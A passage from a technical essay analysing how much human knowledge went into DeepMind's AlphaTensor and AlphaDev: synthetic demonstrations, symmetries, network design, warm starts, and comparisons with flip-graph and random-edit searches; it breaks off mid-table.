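*Reusability Report* (Zen, Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) uses DeepMind's released code for this system to compare three kinds of training: demonstrations only, reinforcement learning only, and both. Each version was trained for 100,000 steps and tested on 1,000 new random circuits for each size from five to eight quantum bits. Combining both gave the lowest average number of T gates, consistent with AlphaTensor's result for matrices.

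The versions ranked differently on three standard circuits that none of them had seen in training. The table gives the number of T gates when the system could use gadgets.

| Circuit | Published result | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 5₄ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| NC Toff₃ | 4 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| Barenco Toff₃ | 4 | 4 | 13 | 12 |

The version trained on demonstrations alone matched the published result every time. Without gadgets it did so again, and the other two versions were never more than one gate behind. If the network learned the gadgets from the demonstrations, that would only partly explain these results, because the version trained on both also had demonstrations and still did badly.

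Zen and colleagues used far less computing power than DeepMind and did not tune the settings, so with more training the combined version might have caught up. Even so, the ranking of the three kinds of training varied by target within the same study. AlphaTensor's ablations cover only 4×4 matrices, so they don't measure how much the demonstrations contributed at other sizes.

### OpenTensor and redundant examples

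DeepMind did not release AlphaTensor's training code, so outsiders have had to rebuild it from the published description. Diego Fiori described his early version in KDnuggets' *First Open Source Implementation of DeepMind’s AlphaTensor* (2023). Like AlphaTensor, his version mixed synthetic data with played games, but it was still training when he wrote, and he had no results to report.

Sun and Li (2024), in *OpenTensor*, went further and changed the generator. They had little computing power and trained their network mainly on demonstrations, and they noticed that it consistently overestimated how many moves a table needed. The generator treats the number of terms it drew as the correct answer, but a shorter answer may exist. Suppose that it draws these two terms:

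| Term | **u** | **v** | **w** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

The terms share **u** and **w**, so adding them only adds their **v** lists, which gives 1, 0. The sum is a single simple tensor that one move can clear, but the stored demonstration trains the network to clear it in two moves and to predict a score of −2 instead of −1. AlphaTensor's filter does not exclude this demonstration because it rejects only terms that contain a list of zeros.

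Sun and Li added a test that compares pairs of lists and discards demonstrations it finds redundant. They report that the test discarded over 70 per cent of the original demonstrations and that the network learned faster when trained on the rest. They also shuffled the order of the terms every ten passes through the data, since the order does not affect the sum.

The 70 per cent figure may not apply to AlphaTensor's larger tables. If the test mainly catches pairs of terms that share two lists, as in the example, it would catch a much smaller share of demonstrations with longer lists. More than half of random eight-term demonstrations contain such a pair when each list has four entries, as for 2×2 matrices, but fewer than 1 per cent of AlphaTensor's demonstrations would with 16 entries per list. Longer lists may still allow shorter answers of a less obvious kind, which no simple test can rule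 out.

OpenTensor reproduced AlphaTensor's training procedure but not its discoveries. The algorithm Sun and Li present multiplies 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications, one more than Strassen's. Each of their experiments took about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card, so the result is little evidence of what the improved generator could do at the scale of DeepMind's training.

### Do the demonstrations contain human knowledge?

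The synthetic demonstrations certainly contain no human algorithm. The chance that 5 million random demonstrations include Strassen-square, with its moves in any order and any equivalent choice of signs, is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. Fawzi and colleagues are therefore right that AlphaTensor began without knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms, even with the demonstrations included.

The method for generating demonstrations also follows from the rules. Each demonstration is a game of random moves played in reverse, from the zero tensor back to a starting position. A program can use the same method in any single-player game whose moves it can undo. The method would be much less useful in chess, because a game reconstructed backwards from checkmate would include many moves that a sensible opponent would avoid.

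AlphaZero received no solved positions for chess or Go, and people had to realise that AlphaTensor would benefit from solved examples. In their announcement, Fawzi and colleagues list "a procedure to generate useful synthetic data" among the crucial components they developed. They also chose what the data should look like. For approximate methods that involve ε, for example, they wrote a new generator that picks a plain number with probability 0.7 and ε, ε² or their inverses with smaller probabilities.

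The proportion of zeros is the most suspicious of these choices. The generator uses 80 per cent zeros, close to the 82 per cent that anyone who knew Strassen-square could have counted in it. Fawzi and colleagues do not explain how they chose this number, and it could be a round figure that worked. Their modular experiments suggest that a close match is unnecessary, since the generator there used only 50 per cent zeros and AlphaTensor still beat Strassen-square by two multiplications.

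At most, then, the network could learn from the distribution how many entries in a typical list should be nonzero. The distribution contained no information about which entries belong together or how one move should relate to the next, and an algorithm works because of those relations. The gadgets in AlphaTensor-Quantum's demonstrations, by contrast, are relations between moves that people had already worked out.

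AlphaTensor's demonstrations therefore fit the loose reading of "tabula rasa" but not the middle one, which allows no examples. The only version known to fit the middle reading is the one without demonstrations, and it did no better than the schoolbook method on 4×4 matrices.

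## Symmetries and network design

Besides the demonstrations, Fawzi and colleagues built several mathematical facts about tensors into AlphaTensor. Most are symmetries, which are ways to rewrite a position or a move without changing the number of multiplications. Fawzi's team also designed the network to suit three-dimensional tables. AlphaDev's designers had fewer symmetries to use and put more effort into how the network reads a program.

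### The same table in other coordinates

A change of basis replaces the numbers in a list with fixed combinations of them. For example, it might turn the pair (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). This loses no information, because half the sum of the new numbers is x and half their difference is y. A square matrix describes the combinations, and a three-dimensional table can have a different matrix for each side. With matrices A, B and C, the new table is

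T′(i, j, k) = Σ A(i, a) B(j, b) C(k, c) T(a, b, c)

where the sum runs over all values of a, b and c.

The rank stays the same. Sun and Li explain that if some number of moves with lists **u**, **v** and **w** clears the old table, the same number with lists A**u**, B**v** and C**w** clears the new one. The conversion also works in reverse, so neither table can have a shorter solution than the other.

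The small task from the section on action spaces shows why this is useful:

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂  
c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁

Its table has a 1 in four of its eight cells. If all three sides switch to sums and differences, the new table has a 4 in cell (1, 1, 1), a 4 in cell (2, 2, 2) and zeros elsewhere. Two moves clear it:

| Move | **u** | **v** | **w** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

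All these entries are in F, although the two-move method needs the fraction ½ in the original coordinates, where the list 1, 0 becomes ½, ½. The change of coordinates therefore lets a player who can only write numbers in F use a method that would otherwise need numbers outside F.

### 100,000 random bases

Fawzi and colleagues generated 100,000 random bases and had AlphaTensor play in all of them in parallel. They give three reasons. The different starting tables make the games more varied, the agent needs to find a good method in only one basis, and methods converted back to the standard basis can contain numbers outside F. The third reason does not apply in arithmetic modulo 2, where F already contains every number.

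AlphaTensor's designers put two limits on the bases. They used the same matrix on all three sides because this did better in early experiments, though they give no figures. They also required its determinant to be 1 or −1. For a 2×2 matrix with rows p, q and r, s, the determinant is ps − qr. A whole-number matrix has a whole-number inverse exactly when its determinant is 1 or −1, so this limit guarantees that whole-number methods still use only whole numbers when converted back. The sum-and-difference matrix has determinant −2, so AlphaTensor could not have used it to find the two-move method above.

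Fawzi and colleagues describe in their supplement how they met the second limit. The program makes one matrix with zeros below the diagonal and another with zeros above it, puts 1 or −1 at random in each diagonal place, and multiplies the two. The determinant of the result is the product of all the diagonal entries, so it is always 1 or −1. Each remaining entry in the two matrices is 0 with probability 0.985 and otherwise 1 or −1. For 4×4 matrix multiplication, there are 240 of these entries, of which only three or four are non-zero on average, so most of the new bases stay fairly close to the original. AlphaTensor rarely played in the original basis. The supplement gives the probability as 250/100,000, which is one game in 400, but then rounds it to 0.0017, or about one in 600.

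Even these mild changes let AlphaTensor find methods with entries outside F. Suppose a good method needs a list that begins −4, −2. The player cannot write −4, but in a basis that replaces the first number with the first minus the second, the list begins −2, −2, which is allowed. Converting it back adds the second number to the first and restores the −4. The 49-multiplication methods that AlphaTensor found for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic contain entries from −4 to 2.

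A change of basis preserves rank but not necessarily speed. When Fawzi and colleagues trained AlphaTensor to reduce running time, they timed only the methods from games in the original basis, because they did not find the others helpful. A likely reason is that conversion can add non-zero entries to the lists, which means more additions.

### Signs, places and order

A signed permutation is a change of basis that only reorders the entries of a list and flips some of their signs, for instance turning (x, y, z) into (−z, x, y). Whenever the search reached a new position, AlphaTensor applied a random signed permutation to the table, passed the result to the network, and undid the change in the moves the network proposed. During training, it changed the positions and their correct moves in the same way. Fawzi and colleagues chose signed permutations over other changes of basis mainly because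 they take little computation. They also keep every entry in F, since F contains the negative of each of its numbers.

AlphaGo Zero's designers had done the same with the eight rotations and reflections of a Go board. A list of 16 entries, as used for 4×4 matrices, has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ signed permutations, so AlphaTensor used a random sample of 100, fixed at the start of each experiment.

The order of moves does not affect the result, so a finished game of 49 moves could have been played in about 6 × 10⁶² orders. From each finished game, AlphaTensor made one additional training game by swapping a random move with the last one. This gave the network new intermediate tables to learn from, with solutions known to be correct. Because order does not matter, different sequences of moves can also lead to the same table, and the search merged these sequences to avoid exploring the same position twice.

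Finally, each move has four versions that differ only in their signs. Fawzi and colleagues picked one standard version, the one in which the first non-zero entries of **u** and **v** are both positive. For example:

| Version | **u** | **v** | **w** |
|---|---|---|---|
| As played | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Standard | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, −2 |

The network trained only on the standard version of each move, so it did not have to learn four equivalent versions. If it still produced several versions of one move, the program added their probabilities together before the search. The rule leaves some duplicates, since doubling **u** has the same effect as doubling **v**. AlphaDev's rule on register order removes duplicates in a similar way.

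All these symmetries hold for three-dimensional tables in general. Matrix multiplication also has its own symmetries, which Fawzi and colleagues used to compare finished methods. Two methods are equivalent if one of these symmetries turns one into the other. All seven-multiplication methods for 2×2 matrices are equivalent to Strassen's. AlphaTensor found more than 50,000 methods with 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and the researchers proved that at least 14,235 of them are not equivalent to one another or to Strassen-square.

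### AlphaTensor's network

AlphaTensor's network is a modified transformer, the type of network used in modern language models. Transformers use attention, which updates each element of the input with information from other elements, using weights the network calculates. The largest table in AlphaTensor's training has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 cells, so comparing them all with one another would require many comparisons.

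Fawzi and colleagues therefore turned the table into three flat grids, each covering two of its three dimensions. For the largest table, each grid has 25 × 25 = 625 cells. Each cell in the grid for the a's and b's starts with the 25 numbers in the table for one a, one b and every c. The network turns these numbers and some other information into 512 features. It also receives the last seven moves and the number of the current move.

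The grids then exchange information in pairs. The network joins each row of one grid to the matching column of another and applies attention within that group of 50 cells. It does this for all three pairs of grids and repeats the process eight times. One round compares 3 × 25 × 50² = 187,500 pairs of cells, whereas full attention over all 1,875 cells would compare about 3.5 million. Fawzi and colleagues report that their design was more efficient than ordinary attention and gave better results, but they give no figures.

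The design also reflects the fact that reordering a tensor's slices doesn't change its rank, the minimum number of moves needed to decompose it, because reordering only relabels the inputs or outputs. Attention does not inherently depend on the order of its inputs, and Fawzi and colleagues wrote that their network disregards the order of rows and columns in the grids.

According to AlphaTensor's pseudocode, however, the network does not ignore order completely. When it first converts a cell into features, it uses separate weights for each of the cell's 25 numbers, so reordering the slices can change the result. The network needs some sense of position because it has to write each entry of a move in the right place. The signed permutations help by training the network on many orderings. They also train it on flipped signs, which the grids do not handle.

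In arithmetic modulo 17, 16 and 1 are both one step from 0, but a network that reads them as ordinary numbers would treat them as far apart. So for the task in this arithmetic, the researchers supplied 2x, 3x and so on up to 16x, all calculated modulo 17, along with each number x in the table.

### Betting on the best result

AlphaZero evaluates a position by its expected (average) result. AlphaTensor's network instead makes eight forecasts for each position, and the search uses the average of the two most optimistic.

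Suppose all eight forecasts for one position are −50. For another position, six are −60 and two are −48. The second has the worse average, −57, so AlphaZero's rule would choose the first. AlphaTensor's rule compares −50 with −48 and chooses the second.

The training penalises errors unequally to produce forecasts at different levels of optimism. For example, one optimistic forecast should be higher than 13 out of 16 results, so the training penalises it 13/3 times as much for being too low as for being too high by the same amount. This pushes the forecast up to the right level.

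Optimistic score predictions suit TensorGame because it has no opponent. A method that AlphaTensor finds once will always work, so a hundred failed games use up only computing time. In chess, an optimistic player would keep hoping for mistakes that a good opponent doesn't make. The ablation replaced AlphaTensor's eight score forecasts with a different prediction method, so it does not isolate the effect of the optimism.

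AssemblyGame has no opponent either, and people want only the best program from it. Yet Mankowitz and colleagues describe AlphaDev's value function as predicting the expected score, as in AlphaZero. AlphaTensor's optimism was therefore a design choice rather than a requirement of this type of game.

### How AlphaDev reads a program

AlphaDev has two networks that process the current position. One is a transformer that takes the program as input, as a sequence of instructions. Each instruction is represented by codes for its operation, such as *mov*, and the locations involved. Unlike TensorGame moves, instructions cannot be freely reordered, so the network must account for their order.

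The other network reads the contents of every register and memory location after the program has run on the test inputs. In the two-number example at the start, registers P and Q hold 1 and register R holds 2 after five moves. A network given only the instructions would have to work out that the 2 remains only in R, but this one receives that information directly. It is a plain two-layer network, and AlphaDev combines its output with the transformer's.

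The result of running the program contains most of the information needed to choose the next move. If two programs leave the same values in registers and memory for every input, and their last comparisons had the same results, then any instructions that complete one will also complete the other. The network therefore does not have to learn how a processor works before it can recognise a promising program. Mankowitz and colleagues call a good representation critical, but published no comparison with a version that lacks either network.

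For sorts of six to eight items, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the transformer with a graph network, which works on points connected by arrows. Their supplement describes a graph with a point for each register and memory location and one for the result of the last comparison. Each instruction adds arrows that show where data flows. For example, a copy from M1 to P adds an arrow from M1 to P. A comparison adds arrows from both registers to the comparison result, and a conditional move adds one arrow from its source and another from that result. Each point also records its values after the program has run on all the inputs.

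The graph shows which values depend on which others, something the transformer has to learn from the text. It suits branchless programs, and the researchers wrote that programs with branches would require significant changes. They introduced the graph together with the restriction on conditional moves, a learned model of the game like MuZero's, and training on correct but imperfect programs, so the improvements on sorts of six to eight items cannot be credited to the graph alone.

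### Compared with AlphaZero

| Part of the design | AlphaZero | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's view of a position | Grids that match the board | Three grids made from the table | Program text or graph, plus registers and memory |
| Symmetries in training | None | Changes of basis, signed permutations, order of moves | None reported |
| Symmetries in the search | None | Signed permutations, merged positions and moves | Some duplicate programs removed |
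| Value used by the search | Expected result | Average of the most optimistic quarter | Expected score, with separate forecasts for correctness and latency |

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero's training worked well with many reasonable ways of representing positions and moves. AlphaTensor needed additions to AlphaZero's design, and Fawzi and colleagues wrote that these substantially improved on a plain AlphaZero agent. Their ablations support this. Outside the project, *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) describes AlphaTensor's architectures as "rather complex", and Sun and Li complained that the number of tricks made the system hard to reproduce.

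### Is a theorem a human prior?

The invariance of rank under an invertible change of basis is a theorem that follows from the rules of TensorGame, so such a change can never rule out the best solution. A strategy can be wrong, and a player who tried to clear as many cells as possible would never find Strassen's method. Sutton's complaint that human knowledge eventually gets in the way therefore has less force against a true symmetry than against a strategy.

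But a true input can still give away the solution. The theorem that seven multiplications are enough for 2×2 matrices also follows from the rules, and its proof is Strassen's method, so a system that started with that proof would have the answer. An input should therefore be judged by how much of the solution it contains. The invariance of rank holds for every three-dimensional table, and someone who knew nothing else would have no idea which seven products to calculate. Building it in reduces the work of learning, but the system still has to discover the method.

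People also had to decide how to use the theorem. They chose to share one matrix across the three sides, make 98.5 per cent of the adjustable entries zero, and use 100 signed permutations. No theorem justifies these choices, which are more like a strategy, since the only reason to prefer them is that they work. Marcus made a similar point about AlphaGo Zero when he called its use of rotations and reflections arguably a mixture of built-in algorithms and knowledge.

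A network might also learn a symmetry from enough data. The best evidence on this comes from other fields, where researchers compare ordinary networks with equivariant ones, which are designed so that transforming the input always transforms the output in a matching way. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on a task about the motion of rigid bodies. The equivariant networks needed less data. Ordinary networks could close this gap if trained long enough on transformed copies of the examples, but the equivariant networks did better at every computing budget tested.

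Many designers have nevertheless moved towards training on transformed copies, which is simpler to implement. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose third version dropped the equivariant design of the second. This approach still needs human input, because people have to know the symmetry to make the copies. AlphaTensor's designers also built in its symmetries mostly through its data.

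Copies have two drawbacks that may apply to AlphaTensor. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that a network trained on copies covering a whole set of symmetries caught up on the task but never became exactly symmetric, and notes that in practice copies usually cover only part of the set. AlphaTensor uses 100 signed permutations, a tiny part of the full set. Copies can also hide useful information. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) argues that when real examples tend to appear in one orientation, both copies and equivariant networks discard the information in that tendency. The matrix multiplication tables are very regular in their original coordinates, and random bases partly scramble that pattern. In the ablations, AlphaTensor did much better with random bases than without them, so the benefits outweighed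 any such loss, at least on 4×4 matrices.

AlphaTensor's symmetries fail the middle reading of "tabula rasa" for the same reason as AlphaGo Zero's rotations, since someone would have to replace them before the system could play a game that does not involve tensors. AlphaDev's transformer and its network for registers and memory come closer to passing, because the transformer is a general method and the network takes its layout from the processor. All of these designs pass the loose reading, since none contains a multiplication method or a sorting program.

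## Starting programs and earlier solutions

All three readings of "tabula rasa" exclude a starting solution. Mankowitz and colleagues gave a starting solution to a version of AlphaDev built for comparison. They also trained another version on correct programs whose origin they do not state. AlphaTensor also learned from correct solutions, but it had found them itself.

| Search | Begins with | Correct solutions it edited or learned from |
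|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev, up to five items | Empty program | Only those from its own games |
| AlphaDev-S, cold start | Empty program | None supplied |
| AlphaDev-S, warm start | Correct sorting program | The starting program |
| AlphaDev variant for six to eight items | Empty program | Correct but overlong programs of unstated origin |
| AlphaTensor | The full table | Its own best games |

### How AlphaDev-S searches

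AlphaDev-S replaces the neural network and tree search with random edits, a 2013 method called stochastic superoptimisation. It keeps a program in a buffer and proposes one change at a time. It may add an instruction, swap two, replace a whole instruction, or change just the operation or one of the locations in an instruction. It then tests the edited program and calculates the cost described earlier, which combines the number of misplaced items with the program's length. AlphaDev-S accepts the edit with high probability if the new cost is lower than the best so far, and otherwise rejects it.

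Mankowitz and colleagues gave AlphaDev-S the same instructions, pruning rules and correctness tests as AlphaDev, and at least as much time and computing power. They consider the cold start the direct comparison, since neither system has a program to build on. They also tuned how often AlphaDev-S proposes each kind of edit. With their best settings, it never proposes adding an instruction, even when the search begins with an empty program. This presumably works because the buffer contains blank slots that the other edits can fill.

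### Fixed sorts

From a cold start, AlphaDev-S did not find the shortest program for sorting three, four or five items. According to the caption to the results, it was "unable to discover a sorting function" at all.

Partial credit does little to help a cold start, in which the search begins from an empty program. The first six instructions of the eight-instruction program for sorting two numbers earn no credit, so if a search adds the instructions in order, its cost function rises with each of those six before it falls. AlphaDev also gets no credit for these instructions, but its value function can learn from finished games that such openings tend to earn credit later.

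With a warm start, AlphaDev-S matched AlphaDev's program lengths of 17, 28 and 42 instructions in less time. For three and five items, it tried orders of magnitude more programs than AlphaDev, but it could test each one without running a neural network.

The starting program was already close to the final one. For three items, the swap move removes one instruction from a standard sorting network's code. For four items, the human benchmark had 28 instructions, so a search that started from it would have had nothing left to find. Mankowitz and colleagues describe the starting programs only as near-optimal and do not give their lengths.

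The cost function also kept the search near its starting point, at least when sorting three items. The tuned weight was 0.05 per instruction, so a correct program of 18 instructions scores 0.90 and one of 17 scores 0.85, where lower is better. A program that misplaces one or more items scores at least 1. Once the search has a correct program of this length, an incorrect one can never score better, so the search can progress only through edits that keep the program correct, which is enough when the record is one instruction away.

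On these small problems, random edits to a human-written program did as well as AlphaDev's learning. The same edits failed without that program, so the starting solution contributed most of the result.

### Variable sorts

The warm start was less useful for routines that accept any number of items up to three, four or five. AlphaDev-S again found nothing from a cold start, and its best warm-start programs were slower than AlphaDev's. In the worst case, AlphaDev explored 12 million programs and AlphaDev-S explored 31 trillion.

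AlphaDev's routine for sorting up to four items shows how much a good program can differ from the human one. The human routine checks how many items there are and then runs a separate sorting network for two, three or four. AlphaDev's routine also treats two items separately, but with three or four it immediately sorts the first three, then uses a simplified routine to insert the fourth if there is one. Given 7, 2, 9, 4, it first produces 2, 7, 9 and then inserts the 4.

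With ordinary comparators, the human layout, which has separate networks for two, three and four items, needs 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 comparators. AlphaDev's layout needs 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, because three comparators can insert a fourth number into a sorted list of three. Getting from the human layout to AlphaDev's requires redirecting the branches and rebuilding the code for four items. AlphaDev-S changes at most two instructions at a time, and many of the intermediate programs would sort incorrectly.

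The comparison on variable sorts is not entirely fair. AlphaDev's reward included measured latency, whereas AlphaDev-S minimised length, which predicts speed poorly once programs have branches. AlphaDev-S may have lost partly because it minimised the wrong quantity. A comparison with both systems minimising length would separate this effect from that of getting stuck, but Mankowitz and colleagues report only latency for the warm-started variable sorts.

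### The exploration hypothesis

Mankowitz and colleagues attribute both failures to limited exploration. They argue that random edits mostly search near the starting point, where there are only incorrect programs from a cold start and only small variations on the human design from a warm start. They think AlphaDev can go further because its value function estimates where a partial program may lead.

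The evidence in "Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning" is a map of the programs that each search produced for sorting up to five items. The paper describes each program by its correctness, latency, length and how many times it used each instruction. It then reduces this data to two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar programs close together. Both versions of AlphaDev-S filled a dense, round patch around their starting points. AlphaDev's programs were more spread out and reached from a region of incorrect programs into a separate region of correct ones.

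The map fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. It covers only one task, and t-SNE distorts distances, so the size of a patch does not reliably show how widely a search explored. It also cannot show that the value function was responsible, because AlphaDev begins every game with an empty program, which by itself stops it from staying near any one design. The researchers could have tested the explanation directly by running AlphaDev without the value function, but they did not report doing so.

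Later work supports the narrower claim that random edits do badly when the search starts from an empty program. Ullrich and Hack tried several standard techniques on branchless sorts, including stochastic search, and none got beyond three items. Their own systematic search also started from an empty program and succeeded for three to five items without a learned value function, so such a search needs good guidance, but the guidance does not have to be learned.

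### The demonstrations for six to eight items

AlphaDev beat the human benchmarks for six, seven and eight items by three, two and one instructions, respectively. These results came from a variant that Mankowitz and colleagues call AlphaDev-M. Besides the learned model and the graph network described earlier, it used "sub-optimal, but correct demonstrations" to guide the search.

AlphaDev-M used these demonstrations through Reanalyse. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method takes positions from stored games, runs a new tree search on each with the current network, and replaces the old training targets with the new visit counts and values. Suppose a stored program sorts six items correctly but wastes an instruction at step 20. A new search from the position before that step may favor a better instruction, and the network would then be trained towards that one instead.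 AlphaTensor's synthetic demonstrations, by contrast, always use the stored move as the training target.

Reanalyse can use games from any source. The AlphaDev supplement cites *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) for the method. That paper used Reanalyse both for an agent that keeps playing and for one that learns only from recorded data. The citation therefore does not establish who or what wrote AlphaDev-M's demonstrations.

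Neither the paper nor the supplement says so either. Google DeepMind's description of the released code lists pseudocode for the agent and the game, together with the discovered programs, but no demonstrations. There are three plausible sources:

- **Human sorting networks.** People could have translated known networks into assembly. Elsewhere in the paper, Mankowitz and colleagues call the human program behind a warm start an "already correct but suboptimal expert demonstration", which is very close to the supplement's wording.
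- **AlphaDev-S.** The researchers had used it to generate correct programs for six and seven items when they studied length and latency. But it had failed from a cold start on smaller sorts, so these programs probably descended from human ones.
- **AlphaDev itself.** While looking for the shortest programs, it also found longer correct ones. The supplement prints versions for three items with 18, 19 and 20 instructions.

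The paper's data statement suggests that these demonstrations were generated automatically, since it describes the training data as "generated synthetically" by procedures explained in the paper. However, the paper doesn't explain how the demonstrations were produced, and a program that translates human sorting networks might also fit that description.

Whether AlphaDev-M counts as tabula rasa depends on where its demonstrations came from. If they were AlphaDev's own programs, they were part of its experience, not human input. If they came from human networks, they were human examples, which even the loose reading of "tabula rasa" forbids. In that case, the agent would have been given correct answers to the problem it was trying to solve, although these would not count as a starting solution because it learned from them instead of editing them.

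Nature Asia quoted Armando Solar-Lezama as saying that AlphaDev needs no guidance from training examples. His remark therefore does not apply to the results for six to eight items. In all three cases, though, the agent found a program shorter than the human benchmark, so it was not simply copying the best human solution.

### AlphaTensor's best games

AlphaTensor did not start from a finished multiplication method, unlike some later searches that begin with the schoolbook algorithm. However, Fawzi and colleagues added its highest-scoring games to the store of demonstrations "to reinforce the good moves made by the agent".

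The collection held 1,000 games, which at about 50 moves each is only 50,000 positions. It supplied 5 per cent of later training, or about 60 million positions over the whole run. Unless the collection changed very quickly, the network must have trained on the same successful positions many times.

This repetition is useful because excellent games are rare. After an ordinary game, the network learns to match how the tree search weighted the possible moves, and newer games soon replace that game in the store. From a demonstration, the network learns to reproduce the next move directly, and it probably learned from the best games in the same way. When the researchers removed this component, the best method found for multiplying 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic needed 52 multiplications instead of 49.

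Replaying AlphaTensor's best games adds no human knowledge about matrix multiplication. The games reflect everything people built into AlphaTensor, including its allowed numbers and symmetries, but the agent chose the moves. A warm-started AlphaDev-S also works from a correct solution, but it has that solution before it starts searching.

### Transfer between matrix sizes

AlphaTensor's results on one problem also helped it with others. Fawzi and colleagues padded the smaller tables with zeros to make them all the same size, so they could train a single agent on every matrix size. In modular arithmetic, only this kind of training reduced the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices from 49 to 47.

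To find out why, Fawzi and colleagues analysed one of the runs that had reached 47. They traced the improvement to two smaller problems, multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×4 matrix and multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×4 matrix. They then trained new agents from scratch, with AlphaTensor's solutions to these problems among the demonstrations.

| Solutions supplied to the new agent | Quickly rediscovered a 47-multiplication method? |
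|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×4 only | No |
| 3×4 by 4×4 only | No |
| Both | Yes |

If the last row of the first 4×4 matrix contains only zeros, the task becomes multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×4 matrix. Dropping the last column of that 3×4 matrix and the last row of the other gives the smallest task, multiplying a 3×3 matrix by a 3×4 matrix. A method for the 4×4 problem therefore also solves the other two, but the agent had to work from the smaller problems to the larger one.

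The experiment does not show what the agent learned from the two solutions or why it needed both. The researchers also do not report how long the agent trained before it succeeded. Still, the result shows that solutions to related problems can help even when they do not contain the answer.

These solutions came from AlphaTensor, not from people. In the original run, the agent had to find them itself, and the best-game collection may have kept them available while it worked on the 4×4 problem. The researchers did not tell the agent how the problems were related, but they chose which sizes to include. That choice saved two multiplications, although it did not give the agent a solution for any size.

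Training one agent on ordinary and modular arithmetic together had a smaller effect. It changed the mix of methods the agent found in ordinary arithmetic, but produced none with fewer multiplications.

### Larger matrices from finished parts

Human solutions entered some of AlphaTensor's published records after training. Fawzi and colleagues report improvements for more than 70 matrix sizes with dimensions up to 12, well beyond the sizes the agent trained on. They found these by combining methods for smaller matrices, a technique that predates AlphaTensor. A program tried the possible combinations and kept the best, with no further learning.

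For example, their method for multiplying a 5×8 matrix by an 8×10 matrix needs 287 multiplications, compared with the previous record of 291. It combines an AlphaTensor method for 3×4 by 4×5 matrices, with 47 multiplications, and an already known method for 2×4 by 4×5 matrices, with 33. The total matches what Strassen's seven products give if the first matrix is cut into blocks of three and two rows. Four of the products then have the larger size and three the smaller:

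4 × 47 + 3 × 33 = 287

Replacing 47 with 48 gives 291, so the whole gain is consistent with AlphaTensor having saved one multiplication in a part that the combined method uses four times. The known method with 33 multiplications was probably not essential, since AlphaTensor matched or beat the best known result for every size it trained on.

The 9×9 case probably depends more on outside work. At the top level, it uses an AlphaTensor method with 15 products of smaller matrices. Nine of these multiply a 6×3 matrix by a 3×3 matrix, using 40 multiplications each, and the other six multiply two 3×3 matrices, using 23 each, for a total of 498. The agent never trained on matrices with six rows, so the 40-multiplication method presumably came from earlier research.

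## What other search methods found on the same problems

AlphaTensor's ablations removed one component at a time from a system that was still learning. A harder test is to remove the learning, keep the human formulation of the problem, and see what an ordinary search finds. Two mathematicians ran this test on matrix multiplication within weeks of AlphaTensor's release, and computer scientists later ran it on sorting.

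### Flip graphs

In October 2022, Kauers and Moosbauer of the University of Linz responded to AlphaTensor with *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, which gave two new methods for multiplying matrices in modular arithmetic. The first, which they found by starting from the schoolbook algorithm, multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method uses the same number, but the two are not equivalent. The second, which they found by starting from AlphaTensor's own solution, multiplies 5×5 matrices with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's.

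Two months later, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, explained the search. A TensorGame player starts with a full table and has no method until the table is empty. Kauers and Moosbauer started with a finished method and changed it in ways that keep it correct. Their basic step, the flip, works on any two moves that share one of their three lists. If the moves are (**u**, **v**, **w**) and (**u**, **v′**, **w′**), the flip replaces them with

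(**u**, **v** + **v′**, **w**) and (**u**, **v′**, **w′** − **w**)

The two new simple tensors add up to the same table as the old ones. In the schoolbook method for 2×2 matrices, for example, the products a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ share the list for a₁:

| | Multiplication | **u** | **v** | **w** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a₁b₁ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Before | a₁b₂ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
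| After | a₁(b₁ + b₂) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| After | a₁b₂ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |

The new first product puts an unwanted a₁b₂ into c₁, and the −1 in the last list cancels it. The method still uses eight multiplications, but a series of flips can create a redundancy. If a method computes a₁b₁, a₁b₂ and a₁(b₁ + b₂) separately, the last is the sum of the other two, so the method can drop one multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer call this a reduction.

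The flip graph has a point for each method (equivalent methods share a point) and a line for each flip or reduction. For 2×2 matrices in modular arithmetic, the part of the graph around the schoolbook method has 272 points and 1,183 lines, seven of which are reductions. Strassen's method is eight steps from the schoolbook method.

The map of 3×3 methods is too big to draw. Kauers and Moosbauer looked at nearly 600,000 methods four steps from the schoolbook one and could not reduce any of them. Random walks still succeed because each step takes very little computation, and a program can take 100 million steps in minutes. More than 95 per cent of walks of up to 10 million steps reached 23 multiplications, the record since 1976.

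For larger matrices, they kept a pool of 20,000 methods with the same number of multiplications and walked from randomly chosen members until they had 20,000 methods with fewer multiplications, then repeated the process from the new pool. The procedure uses no network, value estimate or training.

| Task | Schoolbook | AlphaTensor | Flip graph, from schoolbook |
|---|---|---|---|
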